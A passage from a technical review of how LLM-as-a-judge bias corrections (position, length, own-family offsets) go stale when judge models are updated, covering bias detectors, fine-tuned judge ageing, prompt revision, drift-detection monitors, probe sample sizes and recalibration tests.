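| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% → 65.5% | 83.5% → 76.5% |

On MT-Bench, Claude gained 11.5 points and Flash 7.5, while GPT-4o and Gemini Pro hardly changed. (With 400 pairs, the test could easily miss a true change of less than 4 or 5 points.)

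The number of ties may explain this. With the plain prompt, Claude declared a tie on 24% of the pairs, while the other four judges did so on 3% or 4%. The human graders also called 24% of the pairs ties, but Claude agreed with them least often, so it was probably calling ties on the wrong pairs. The combined strategy helped both Claude and Flash, but it cut Claude's ties to about 12% and raised Flash's from 4% to 16%. If Claude's successor doesn't overuse ties, much of the 11.5-point gain may disappear.

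The benefit also depends on the task. Llama gained 4.5 points on MT-Bench but lost 13 on LLMBar, where every pair has a correct answer, so each tie counts as an error. Ties don't explain the whole loss, since Llama also lost 8 points when it scored the criteria in a single call, without the swap. Asking only for step-by-step analysis didn't lower agreement for any judge on either benchmark, and it raised Claude's by 13 points on LLMBar. Soumik recommends it as the default for untested judges, which would include any new release.

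A judge's agreement with people can improve without its biases shrinking. The combined prompt improved Claude's agreement, but Claude's score on expanded answers went from −0.12 to +0.14, so a slight preference for short answers became a slight preference for long ones. Its preference for markdown rose from 0.68 to 0.73.

These results show that a prompt's effect depends on the judge, but they don't test an update, because none of the five judges is a newer release of another. The most closely related judges are Flash and Pro, which come from the same company and generation, and only Flash benefited. Soumik also accessed GPT-4o and both Gemini models through aliases between April and June 2025, so a provider could have changed one of them during the study.

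Soumik uses the results to build a procedure for choosing a strategy by model family, which selects the combined strategy for Claude. That choice is based on results from Claude Sonnet 4, so a team that applies it to Claude Sonnet 5.5 is in effect reusing a parameter stored from the older model.

### A helper model that reviews verdicts

Yang, Bao and colleagues, in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025), leave the judge unchanged and train a second model to check its verdicts. This Reasoning-based Bias Detector receives the question, the answers, the judge's verdict, the judge's name and a description of four biases. It writes an analysis that ends in "yes" if it finds bias and "no" if it doesn't. After a "yes", the judge reads the analysis and decides again. This repeats until the detector finds no bias or a set number of rounds is reached. The four biases are position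 bias, length bias, bandwagon bias (a preference for whichever answer most people supposedly favour) and sentiment bias (a preference for answers with a positive tone).

To train the detector, the team gave judges questions in an original and an altered version. To create a length bias, they cut the correct answer to a maths problem down to its final number and left the wrong answer with all its working. They counted a verdict as biased if the judge was right on the original and wrong on the altered version. Another model wrote an analysis of each verdict, and the team kept the analyses that reached the right conclusion.

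This produced 1,669 training examples. According to the appendix of *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, the verdicts for each bias came from a single judge: Llama 3.1 405B for length, GPT-4o for position, GPT-4o mini for bandwagon and Claude 3.5 Haiku for sentiment. The team then tested the detector with these four judges and four others. The table shows accuracy on the altered questions, using an 8-billion-parameter detector for length and the smallest detector, with 1.5 billion parameters, for sentiment.

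| Judge | Length, without → with 8B detector | Sentiment, without → with 1.5B detector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.2% → 92.0% | 64.4% → 68.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22.6% → 87.0% | 69.5% → 70.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.8% → 85.4% | 70.5% → 72.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.2% → 94.0% | 86.1% → 83.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61.9% → 93.7% | 87.4% → 84.8% |
| GPT-4o | 71.6% → 91.2% | 82.4% → 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.2% → 93.4% | 78.4% → 77.6% |
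| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.0% → 96.4% | 81.4% → 79.4% |

For length bias, the detector worked as well with the four judges that supplied no training verdicts (an average gain of 37.3 points) as with the four that did (37.1 points). The gain depended on how badly the judge did without the detector.

One reason may be that the detector acts partly as a second judge. In its published analyses, it often solves the problem itself before deciding whether the verdict was biased. It would then help a stronger judge less, which fits the sentiment results. The smallest detector improved the three weakest judges and made the other five slightly worse, by at most 3 points on about 500 questions. The 8B detector improved all eight judges on the same test. Still, an update often brings a stronger judge while the detector stays the same, so a detector that helps the current judge could make a later one worse.

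The gains were much smaller on questions from other benchmarks. For length bias, the 8B detector raised average accuracy by 1 point on LLMBar and 2 on JudgeBench, but it lowered Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy on JudgeBench from 80.7% to 74.1%. A 14B detector raised average accuracy by 11 and 7 points, respectively.

The detector is given the judge's verdict but not its reasoning. This should make the detector easier to keep after an update, because a new judge still produces the same kind of verdict even if its explanations are different or hidden. A detector that used the reasoning would be more exposed, since Zhang and Yang found that old and new versions of a judge often assess the same proposal differently in their written rationales. The judge's name could be a weak point, because the prompt instructs the detector to consider how capable the named model is, and the detector's training can't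 have covered models released afterward. But Yang and colleagues report similar performance when they leave the name out.

The correction also depends on the judge acting on the warning. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept their flagged verdicts more often than smaller models did. This protects sound verdicts that the detector flags by mistake, but it also leaves biased ones uncorrected. A team can't tell in advance how a new release will respond to the warnings.

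*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) comes closest to testing the detector on later judges. It applies the 8B detector to newer judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, and compares the detector with two prompts. One prompt names the bias to avoid, and the other has the judge criticise its own verdict for that bias and decide again. Self-criticism gave the highest accuracy in most combinations of judge and bias. Without correction, Opus 4.6 was already more than 95% accurate on three of the seven biases, which left little room for improvement on those three.

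Yang and colleagues had argued that judges were too limited in self-reflection for prompting to correct deep-rooted biases. When they told Llama 3.1 70B to avoid length bias, its accuracy rose only from 56.2% to 57.6%. Newer judges may be better at examining their own verdicts, but the two results aren't directly comparable because a plain warning is a weaker remedy than a separate round of criticism. Self-criticism has the advantage that the critic is updated along with the judge. The detector adds only about 1.5 seconds and a quarter of a cent per verdict, but somebody has to decide when to retrain it.

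### Fine-tuned judges and newer answers

A team that fine-tunes an open-weight model as its judge holds the weights, so nobody else can change them. But the answers the judge grades change as the candidate models improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects a judge's accuracy.

For a judge trained on older models' answers, future-proofing is its accuracy on newer models' answers minus its accuracy on older ones. Backward compatibility is the accuracy on older answers of a judge trained on newer answers, minus that of a judge trained on older answers. The refresh advantage is the same difference between the two judges, measured on newer answers.

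Singh and colleagues approximated a timeline by dividing nine models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained a correct and an incorrect solution from the same model. A judge earned credit for a pair only if it chose the correct solution in both presentation orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The judges in the table were trained both to imitate good explanations and to prefer correct verdicts to incorrect ones.

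| Base model | Trained on older answers: accuracy on older → newer | Trained on newer answers: accuracy on older → newer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5% → 55.3% | 57.6% → 59.3% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.7% → 53.3% | 58.8% → 60.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.4% → 65.2% | 68.5% → 71.1% |

Across three base models and three training methods, every judge trained on older answers did 0.9 to 6.2 points worse on newer ones. Ageing explains only part of this drop, because the base models also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points without any fine-tuning. Newer models' mistakes are probably harder to spot. The refresh advantage is better evidence that a judge has become outdated, since it compares two judges on the same answers. It ranged from 0.3 to 7.6 points across the nine cases.

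Retraining changed accuracy on older answers only slightly, by between −3.3 and +2.1 points, so a team can usually replace the old judge with the retrained one and still grade its older candidates. The accuracy loss on newer answers was also smaller on MMLU-Pro, which relies more on knowledge. The two judges tested there with the training method used in the table lost only about 1 point.

A fine-tuned judge can do worse on new questions than on new answers to familiar ones. The 24B judge trained on newer answers scored 81.3% on fresh answers to questions from its training set, but 71.1% on questions outside that set. A team that replaces its test questions every year should expect its fine-tuned judge to score lower than it did in validation on familiar questions.

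Singh and colleagues also tried updating a judge trained on older answers by giving it about 1,000 more training steps on newer ones, compared with 2,800 for training from scratch. They report that this almost closed the gap for two of the three base models. On unseen questions, however, the published accuracy of the 24B judge in this experiment rose only from 65.4% to 66.1% on newer answers, while a judge trained from scratch by the same method reached 69.7%.

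The study measures accuracy on questions with known answers, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning that removes a length bias keeps working on newer answers. Fine-tuning also doesn't reliably remove such biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that Skywork-Reward-V2, a model trained specifically to score answers, was still highly susceptible to several of them. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the fine-tuned judge Prometheus 2 chose the better answer only 1.4% of the time when the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred the other one. Llama 3.1 70B, which wasn't trained as a judge, did so 65.6% of the time.

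If the team wants a newer base model, it has to train the judge again. It can reuse its labelled pairs, but it may need a new source of explanations. Singh and colleagues used explanations written by GPT-4o, which is about to be retired.

### When to revise a judge's prompt

The cases a prompted judge grades change in the same way, and revising a prompt is easier than retraining a model. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, studied when to revise the prompt and what it costs. They define judge drift as a fixed judge's loss of agreement with human graders as the cases change, so their experiments never change the model behind the judge.

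The judges, GPT-5.4 nano and an open-weight Gemma 4 model, scored 500 turns of online-shopping conversations from 1 to 5. As human scores came in, software revised the prompt by rewriting its scoring rubric, adding rules or choosing worked examples. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of good and bad conversations.

A revised prompt could then do far worse than the original. In one set of runs with the GPT judge, rewriting the rubric had reduced the average error to 0.36 points, less than half the original prompt's. Just after the change, the error jumped to 1.10 points, 78% above the original prompt's. After the next scheduled revision it rose to 1.33, more than twice the original prompt's, and it fell to 0.44 only after the last revision. Kleinkop and colleagues suspect that the rubric had become too specialised for the earlier conversations, but they didn't establish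 the cause. A prompt tuned closely to one judge's errors might fail in a similar way with a new judge, so it is worth testing the original prompt alongside the tuned one after an update.

The timing of revisions matters too. The standard schedule revised the prompt after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. An alternative schedule revised it whenever the error over a window of recent turns reached a threshold. With a window of 20 turns and a threshold of 0.4 points, the overall error fell from 0.53 to 0.47 for rubric rewriting and from 0.59 to 0.49 for GEPA, a method that evolves a set of competing prompts. A window of 50 turns and a threshold of 0.6 needed fewer revisions, but the error for rubric rewriting was 0.56, slightly worse than with the standard schedule.

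Such a trigger responds to errors whatever their cause, so it should also react to a judge update, although Kleinkop and colleagues didn't test this. It needs human scores for recent turns. In the experiments, every turn received a human score immediately, which few teams could afford.

Revision can use far more computation than judging alone. With the Gemma judge, the most accurate method used about 18.7 million tokens for 500 turns, or roughly 37,000 per turn. A larger version of the same method used 26.3 million tokens but was no more accurate.

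The best method also depended on the judge. Only two of the 23 configurations were among the best compromises between error and cost for both judges, and both rewrote only the rubric. After an update, a team may therefore need to reconsider both its prompt and its method for revising it.

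## Detecting that a correction has gone stale

A team knows when to check its corrections if the provider announces an update, but it has to detect unannounced changes itself. In both cases, it also has to find out which of its stored parameters no longer fit. The judge's average score isn't enough for this, because it also moves when the candidates get better or worse, and it can stay the same while a bias changes.

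### What to log with each score

To work out later what changed, a team needs a record of everything that went into a score.

| What to log | What it can reveal later |
|---|---|
| Date and time | When a shift began |
| Model name requested, model name returned, and the service that handled the call | A moved alias, a redirect or a faulty proxy |
| Full prompt, or its version number | An edited rubric or template |
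| Temperature, reasoning and length settings | Settings that a new model ignores or rejects |
| Raw reply, and whether the parser could read it | Verdicts that came from the parser |
| Uncorrected score, correction version and stored parameters | Scores that need correcting again |

The prompt needs its own entry in the log because editing it can move scores as much as a new model can. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, ChatGPT judged the same eight saved Gemini outputs under three versions of the judging setup. The average score was 0 out of 10 under the first version, 8 under the second and 10 under the third. If the log recorded only the model's name, this would look like a large change in the judge. The paper recommends never pooling scores from different versions.

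Parser failures can also look like a change in the judge. In one experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, two judges debated each verdict, and accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points between the first round and the last. But the program counted an unreadable first-round reply as a vote for answer A, and saved neither the raw replies nor a record of the failures. Yang, Hou and Yang therefore can't tell how much of the gain came from the debate. In a test for position bias, the same rule would count every unreadable reply as a preference for the first answer, so a new judge that formats its replies differently could appear to have gained a bias.

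Sunkavalli avoided this problem by saving all 110,571 requests and replies word for word. When a judge returned a score that the rubric didn't allow, the software moved it to the nearest permitted value but kept the original. Similarly, a team that saves only corrected scores, without the correction's parameters, can't undo the correction if it turns out to be stale.

### Checking whether the model itself has changed

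A model name in the log doesn't prove that the same model answered. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked 189 endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve particular models) every hour for more than four months. Each time, they sent the letter "x", asked for a single token in reply, and compared its log probabilities with earlier ones. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks of one endpoint cost 14 cents a year.

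They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and none of the providers they contacted gave details that would show which had changed.

The check needs log probabilities, which GPT-6 Astra doesn't return. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's output. The method looks for border inputs, which are prompts with two or more almost equally likely next tokens, so even a tiny change in the model alters the replies. But it relies on a low temperature for its sensitivity, and GPT-6 Astra doesn't let customers set one.

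*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that detects changes by comparing whole batches of a model's replies. Each check takes 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts. In tests on self-hosted models, the method detected a new model version, a compressed copy of the same model and new serving software at the first check after the change. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

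An alarm from any of these methods is a reason to test the judge, but it doesn't show that a correction is stale. When the system built by Leshin and colleagues flagged a change at the provider Parasail, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. The switch may not have affected any judge's length bias.

Sunkavalli ran a similar check using the judging task itself. Every judge was due to score the same 12 essays at temperature 0 at the start, partway through and at the end of the study. The check found only one change, an obvious one: all 12 requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were refused because the provider had restricted access to it.

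### A running bet on fixed anchors

When a product's scores fall, either the product has got worse or the judge has become harsher. In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li (2026) separates the two with an anchor set of human-labelled examples. The current judge scores one randomly chosen anchor after every few live outputs. A change in the product can't affect the anchors or their human labels, so if the gap between judge and human scores on the anchors changes, the judge must have changed.

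With all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the monitor converts each gap to

g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

A value of 0.5 means that the judge and the human graders agree, and lower values mean that the judge is harsher. Before monitoring starts, the team has the judge score every anchor and stores the average, g₀. The monitor then keeps a running total that begins at 1. To test whether the judge has become harsher, it multiplies the total after each anchor by

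1 + λ · (g₀ − g)

A second total, with g − g₀ in the brackets, tests whether the judge has become more lenient. λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor sets using only earlier gaps.

Suppose g₀ is 0.50 and λ is 1. Human graders gave an anchor 0.75, and the judge now gives it 0.50, so g is 0.375. The factor is 1 + (0.50 − 0.375) = 1.125, and the total rises from 1 to 1.125. If the judge scores the next anchor 0.25 higher than the human graders did, the factor is 0.875 and the total falls to 0.98. For an unchanged judge, the factor averages exactly 1, whatever the size of the bet λ. If the judge scored every anchor 0.25 lower than the human graders did, the total would pass 100 after 40 anchors.

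Statisticians call such a running total an e-process. If the judge hasn't changed, the bet is fair, and a total that starts at 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often the team checks it. Li's first dataset has five grading criteria with two totals each, so an alarm threshold of 100 for each of the ten totals keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 10%.

A separate monitor checks for falling scores on the live outputs. When it raises an alarm, the team waits for a fixed number of further outputs, which Li calls the guard window. If the anchors raise an alarm before the window closes, the team attributes the drop to the judge. Otherwise, they attribute it to the system. If both have changed, the team still attributes the drop to the judge, because a changed judge's scores are not reliable evidence that the system has got worse.

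### How well the anchor monitor works

Li tested the monitor on simulated streams of 1,200 outputs in which the judge changed after the first 300. The streams used two datasets, HelpSteer2, which contains assistant answers with human ratings, and TL;DR, which contains summaries. The table shows how often the monitor detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.5 Flash in 60 streams.

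| Anchors | How often the judge scored one | Detected, HelpSteer2 | Detected, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Once every 20 outputs | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | Once every 8 outputs | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | Once every 5 outputs | 100% | 83% |

The smallest setup missed the change because it scored only 45 anchors in the 900 outputs that followed. Even the largest needed a median of about 500 outputs on HelpSteer2, or 100 anchor scores, to raise the alarm. (The 60 detections out of 60 probably include two false alarms from before the switch, because Li's comparison with other methods gives 97% for the same test.)

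Flash is a smaller model from a different product line, so this switch isn't an ordinary update, although Li calls it a silent version bump. The size of the shift is still realistic. Average scores rose by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the version changes Sunkavalli measured moved scores by 0.02 to 0.13 of the scale.

The monitor never flagged the switch to Flash as a decline in the system, but this was an easy test because Flash is more lenient and the monitor for live outputs reacts only to falling scores. For a harder test, Li gave the same model a stricter prompt, which lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.23. The system also got worse in half of the 120 streams per dataset.

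| Guard window | Judge change blamed on the system, HelpSteer2 | Judge change blamed on the system, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 outputs | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 outputs | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 outputs | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

A longer window gives the anchors more time to catch up, and its only drawback is a later verdict. Scoring too few anchors is a more serious mistake. When Li simulated a judge that had become 0.25 harsher, the rule correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 HelpSteer2 streams with 200 anchors scored at a rate of one in five. With 50 anchors at one in twenty and a window of 50 outputs, it attributed the change to the system in 48 of the 60, which would have led a team to start repairing a product that had nothing wrong with it.

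Li also tried what the paper describes as the usual industry practice, which is to run a z-test on the most recent anchor gaps after every new one. It raised false alarms in 75% of the HelpSteer2 streams in which nothing changed, compared with 3% for the e-process. Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so at least one false alarm is likely over hundreds of tests. An older method called Page–Hinkley, with a threshold Li tuned on unchanged streams, kept false alarms to 8% but detected the switch to Flash only 8% of the time.

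All of these streams reuse saved scores, so the unchanged judge always gives an anchor the same score and the baseline g₀ is exact. A live judge's scores vary from call to call, so a baseline measured in a single pass would have a small error. Because the monitor's betting test runs indefinitely, that error could eventually trigger a false alarm. Scoring the anchors several times at the start would reduce this risk.

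### Twenty essays for a planned update

When the team knows the date of the update, it can compare the two versions once instead of monitoring continuously. Sunkavalli tested a monitor in which both versions score the same essays and a paired t-test checks whether their scores differ on average. Pairing makes the test efficient because differences in writing quality between essays cancel out.

With 20 essays, the monitor detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. The exception was the 19-point shift between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which needed about 100 essays. False alarms occurred 4% to 6% of the time. These rates come from drawing small samples from essays that the judges had already scored, so Sunkavalli hasn't yet used the monitor to catch a new update.

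Monitoring agreement with human scores was less efficient. With 20 essays, it detected even the 133-point shift between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 only 77% of the time. It also doesn't show the direction or size of the shift, both of which a team needs to adjust a severity offset.

The paired test needs only the old judge's saved scores, so it works after the old judge is no longer available. Because it uses no human labels, it can't show which version is closer to human graders. It also isn't suitable for constant use, because a team that ran it every week at the 5% level, with a fresh set of essays each time, would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Li's running bet is better for watching a judge that might change at any time.

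### What a steady average can hide

Both monitors track the judge's average severity, so they are a good check on a stored severity offset. Other parameters can change while the average stays the same.

Suppose half the anchors are good and half are bad. The old judge passes 85% of the good ones and fails 75% of the bad ones, so it passes 55% of all anchors. The new judge is better at both, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 85%, and it also passes 55%. The average gap hasn't moved, but both stored error rates are wrong. If 80% of a candidate's outputs are good, the new judge passes 79% of them, and the Rogan–Gladen formula with the old rates gives

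(0.79 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.90

The estimate is 10 points too high, but nothing triggered the anchor monitor's alarm. Tracking good and bad anchors separately solves this, because each group can then be used to check one stored error rate.

A new length bias can cancel out in the same way. If half the anchors are long and half are short, and the new judge scores the long ones 0.05 higher and the short ones 0.05 lower, the average score doesn't change. Position bias can't show up when the judge scores anchors one at a time, and a bonus for outputs from the judge's own model family can't show up if none of the anchors came from that family.

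The mix of weak and strong anchors also matters. Given the shifts that Zhang and Yang measured, Gemma 4 would appear only 0.06 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on an anchor set with equal numbers of weak, middling and strong proposals, because shifts in opposite directions nearly cancel out.

Zhang and Yang therefore look at more than the average in their pre-deployment test, which takes about 200 calls. They reject a new judge if more than half of its scores are identical or if it barely separates clean proposals from flawed ones. Next they check whether the two versions agree with each other on the ranking of the anchors less than each version agrees with itself when it repeats its scores. If neither problem appears, they recommend recalibrating when more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions change. For the update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, 12.5% of decisions changed on the anchors.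 The diagnosis was correct, but the test understated the problem, since 33% of decisions changed in the main pool.

Fixed anchors also miss errors that the judge makes only on a new candidate's outputs, so some labels have to be fresh. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a deployed system that collects fresh labels every week. At least three people rate a new sample of about 300 explanations, with extra weight on recent additions to the catalogue. If the judge falls outside the range of the human raters, the team tunes it again. The judge stayed within that range every week during a large online trial, so this check has not yet been shown to work in practice.

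### A bias probe for each stored parameter

A team can check whether a correction still fits by running a bias probe that is sensitive to the parameter the correction stores. The team should run the probe on the old judge when it fits the correction, and save the result with the parameter. After an update, it runs the same probe on the new judge and compares the two results.

**Swapped pairs** test whether a stored correction for position bias still fits the judge. The team shows the judge pairs of real answers in both orders, and repeats some pairs in the same order so that it can subtract random changes. *Justice or Prejudice?* separated the two effects in 2024 by measuring a robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the change being tested, and a consistency rate, the share that stay the same when the judge sees an identical prompt again.

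A team can use the flip rate to check whether it still needs to ask in both orders, but not to check a stored position term b, because the flip rate doesn't show which position the judge favours. If the judge returns probabilities, b is half the difference between the log-odds in the two orders, since (d + b) − (d − b) = 2b. Otherwise, the team can compare how often the judge picks the first position in both orders with how often it picks the second position in both.

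Testing a judge on pairs of identical answers is a useful check on the whole pipeline, but it cannot replace testing on real pairs. Soumik's judges did well on identical answers and still changed verdicts on real pairs. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) uses identical pairs to measure a judge's "dark current", meaning verdicts other than a tie when the answers do not differ. The paper advises keeping blank answers separate from ordinary text, since a failure on blank input may come from the software around the judge.

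**Length-padded pairs** test a length coefficient. In Soumik's pairs, one model wrote both the short and the expanded answer, so a judge's preference for its own model family can't affect the result. The padded answer should be otherwise better in some pairs and worse in others, as in the tests by Lukassen and colleagues.

The team should compare the new judge's result with the old judge's result on the same padded pairs, not with the coefficient, because the coefficient also reflects the useful detail in ordinary long answers.

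**Own-family pairs of known quality** check an own-family offset. Each pair has one answer from the judge's family and one from another family, and an answer key or human graders establish which is better or that the two are equally good. The prompt leaves out who wrote them. After an update, the team can reuse the old pairs to see whether the judge's preference for its family has changed, but it needs new pairs to see whether the updated judge favours its own answers. In Soumik's 100 pairs of this kind, each model wrote its own side.

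Software can write many of these probes. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool from the RAND Corporation that rewrites a team's own examples. It makes them longer or shorter, rephrases them, changes their layout, or turns a good answer into a bad one to see whether the judge notices. People can accept, edit or reject each rewrite. For most tests, the researchers accepted the rewrites unchanged, but when they asked the tool to add subtle violations to records of AI agents at work, they had to edit 14 of 16.

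Using the team's own examples is important because judges behave differently on different tasks. In tests by Norman and colleagues, some of the 21 judges shifted by as many as 14 places in the ranking from one benchmark to another. A judge that passes a public set of probes may still fail on the outputs the team grades.

### How many pairs a probe needs

Dev and colleagues used only ten examples for most of their tests. Ten examples can reveal a severe failure, but they can't distinguish two versions of a judge. If the flip rate falls from 15% to 8%, ten pairs will typically show one or two flips before the update and one or none after it.

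To compare two rates, p₁ and p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a team needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

pairs per version. For 15% and 8%, this is 7.84 × 0.2011 / 0.0049, or about 322. A slightly more exact version of the formula gives 325. Every pair takes two calls, so the probe costs 650 calls per version, plus any repeats. The table applies the more exact version to illustrative changes in each stored parameter.

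| Correction to check | What the probe measures | Old judge → new judge | Items per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Flip rate on swapped pairs | 15% → 8% | 325 |
| Length coefficient | How often the longer of two equal answers wins | 65% → 50% | 170 |
| Own-family offset | How often the family's answer wins against an equal one | 60% → 54% | 1,070 |
| Sensitivity | Share of good anchors that pass | 85% → 75% | 250 |
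| Specificity | Share of bad anchors that fail | 75% → 90% | 100 |

The own-family offset is the hardest to check. If it falls from 10 points to 4, the stored offset is badly wrong, but detecting the change reliably takes more than a thousand pairs. A team with only 100 pairs would usually see no significant difference and might wrongly conclude that the stored offset still fits.

The number of pairs the team needs depends mostly on the size of the change it wants to detect. A length coefficient that falls from 0.8 to 0 produces the 15-point change in the table when one answer is a standard deviation longer than the other. Detecting a change of only 5 points, from 55% to 50%, takes about 1,560 pairs per version instead of the 170 needed for 15 points. The team should therefore decide how large an error in the corrected scores it can accept, then calculate the number of pairs from that.

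These figures are for two independent samples. If both versions judge the same pairs, the team can use McNemar's test, as Yang, Hou and Yang did to compare accuracy between releases. The test counts only the pairs on which the two versions behave differently. Suppose the old judge flips on 15% of pairs and the new one on 8%, and 6% of all pairs flip under both. The team then needs about 175 pairs instead of 325. If the old judge's flips are unrelated to the new one's, using the same pairs doesn't reduce the number needed.

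Running several probes at once raises the risk of a false alarm. Five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Testing each at the 1% level keeps the overall risk below 5% but requires about 50% more pairs.

If a judge may change without notice, the team can turn a probe into a running bet like Li's. With a stored flip rate of 15% and λ = 1, the monitor multiplies its total by 1.85 when swapping a pair flips the verdict and by 0.85 when it doesn't. The bet is fair as long as the rate stays at 15%, because the average factor is 0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1. If the monitor keeps one total to detect a rise in the flip rate and another to detect a fall, an alarm threshold of 40 keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5%. If the flip rate doubled to 30%, the total for a rise would reach 40 after roughly 50 pairs. These figures are calculated,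 and the method still needs a trial on swapped pairs with a real judge, since Li tested the bet only on anchor scores.

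## Fitting a correction again: steps, limits and cost

The team has to fit its corrections again when a bias probe shows that a stored parameter no longer fits, or when a provider announces that it will shut down the judge model. It should leave the fitting until last, because an offset can bring a new judge's average back to the old level even if the judge now gives nearly every output the same score, which would hide the failure.

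### While the old judge is still available

The team first needs to settle the new judge's prompt and settings, because a later change to either would require fitting everything again. In tests by Sunkavalli, asking for one overall mark instead of five separate ones shifted severity by as much as 0.79 standard deviations on the same essays, and the direction of the shift depended on the judge.

Both judges then score the same anchor set, bias probes and sample of recent outputs from the current candidates. Each judge should score the anchors at least twice, since the repeats show how much of a ranking is noise. If the old judge shuts down before a team has repeat scores from it, the team can't tell how many of the later changes in rank are noise. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 before the model had scored the English essays, so the study can compare it with Sonnet 4.5 in only one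 language.

### Three checks before any refitting

In Zhang and Yang's pre-deployment test, each of the three questions has its own remedy.

| Question | Warning sign on the anchors | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Do the scores still discriminate? | More than half the scores are identical, or separation is below 0.30 | Withhold the new judge |
| Have the ranks moved? | The two versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself | Rescore everything with the new judge, or keep the old one |
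| Have decisions changed? | More than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions differ | Recalibrate on the anchors |

Separation is the gap between the average scores of clean and flawed anchors, measured in standard deviations. Recalibration comes last because it can correct only a shift that moves every score by the same amount.

The test takes about 200 calls, enough for each version of the judge to score 48 anchors twice, but smaller sets can work. When Zhang and Yang drew random subsets of their anchors, 24 were usually enough to reach the same diagnosis as the full set for a healthy judge, provided they included both clean and flawed proposals. When they drew eight anchors without regard to quality, 62% of the draws lacked the mix needed to calculate separation.

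Separation alone is also an unreliable alarm. The collapsed Mistral judge had a separation of 0.24, so close to the threshold that resampling the anchors raised the alarm only 51% of the time. The share of identical scores, 93% in the main pool, clearly showed the collapse.

Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds by convention and wrote them down formally only after they had seen part of their data. They then checked the 10% threshold by leaving out each of the three open-weight upgrades in turn, and any value from 2% to 12% would have led to the same choices. The exact number therefore hardly mattered for these three upgrades, but 10% may not suit other judges or tasks.

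The second question has a bigger problem. Its warning sign appears for every version change for which Zhang and Yang measured the noise, including the Qwen upgrade, which they describe as mainly a shift in the zero point. A team that followed the table literally would therefore never reach the third question. It would do better to decide in advance how much change in rank it can accept. One measure is how far turnover in the top 30% exceeds the judges' own noise. The excess was 9 percentage points for the GPT update, 12 for Qwen and 35 for Gemma. A team that mostly uses a pass mark might tolerate the GPT and Qwen figures, but the Gemma figure would be hard to justify for any shortlist.

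### The test on two commercial updates

Zhang and Yang fixed the thresholds before testing the update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. Separation on the anchors was 3.52 for the old version and 3.11 for the new one, both far above the 0.30 threshold. Between the two versions, 12.5% of decisions changed, and the recommendation was to recalibrate.

For this update they applied only the separation and decision thresholds. The update would have failed the rank check, because the two versions' rankings of the anchors correlated at 0.85, while each version's correlation with itself was 0.89 or higher. The gap was wider in the main pool, where the correlation was 0.66 between versions and 0.82 for GPT-5.5 with itself.

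Zhang and Yang recalibrated by fitting an isotonic map (a stepped curve that never falls) from GPT-5.4's scores to GPT-5.5's. They fitted it on the 48 anchors and tested it on the main pool, where it cut the share of accept-or-reject decisions that differed from 33% to 19%.

They made this comparison after the planned analysis had found no benefit. That analysis measured the overlap between the two versions' top-30% shortlists, which was 73% with or without the map. The map is a curve that never falls, so it can't reverse the order of two proposals and could hardly have changed the overlap. Recalibration therefore helps a team that uses a pass mark, but not one that picks the best 30%. The remaining 19% is also disagreement with GPT-5.5, not with human reviewers. The map made old decisions more like the new judge's, but this comparison doesn't show whether it made them more accurate.

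A second trial compared two DeepSeek models, a cheaper "flash" version and a stronger "pro" version. The pro version was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient and changed 16.7% of decisions on the anchors, so the test again indicated a need for recalibration. Zhang and Yang didn't rescore the main pool with these models, so it is unknown whether recalibrating would have helped.

### What refitting repairs

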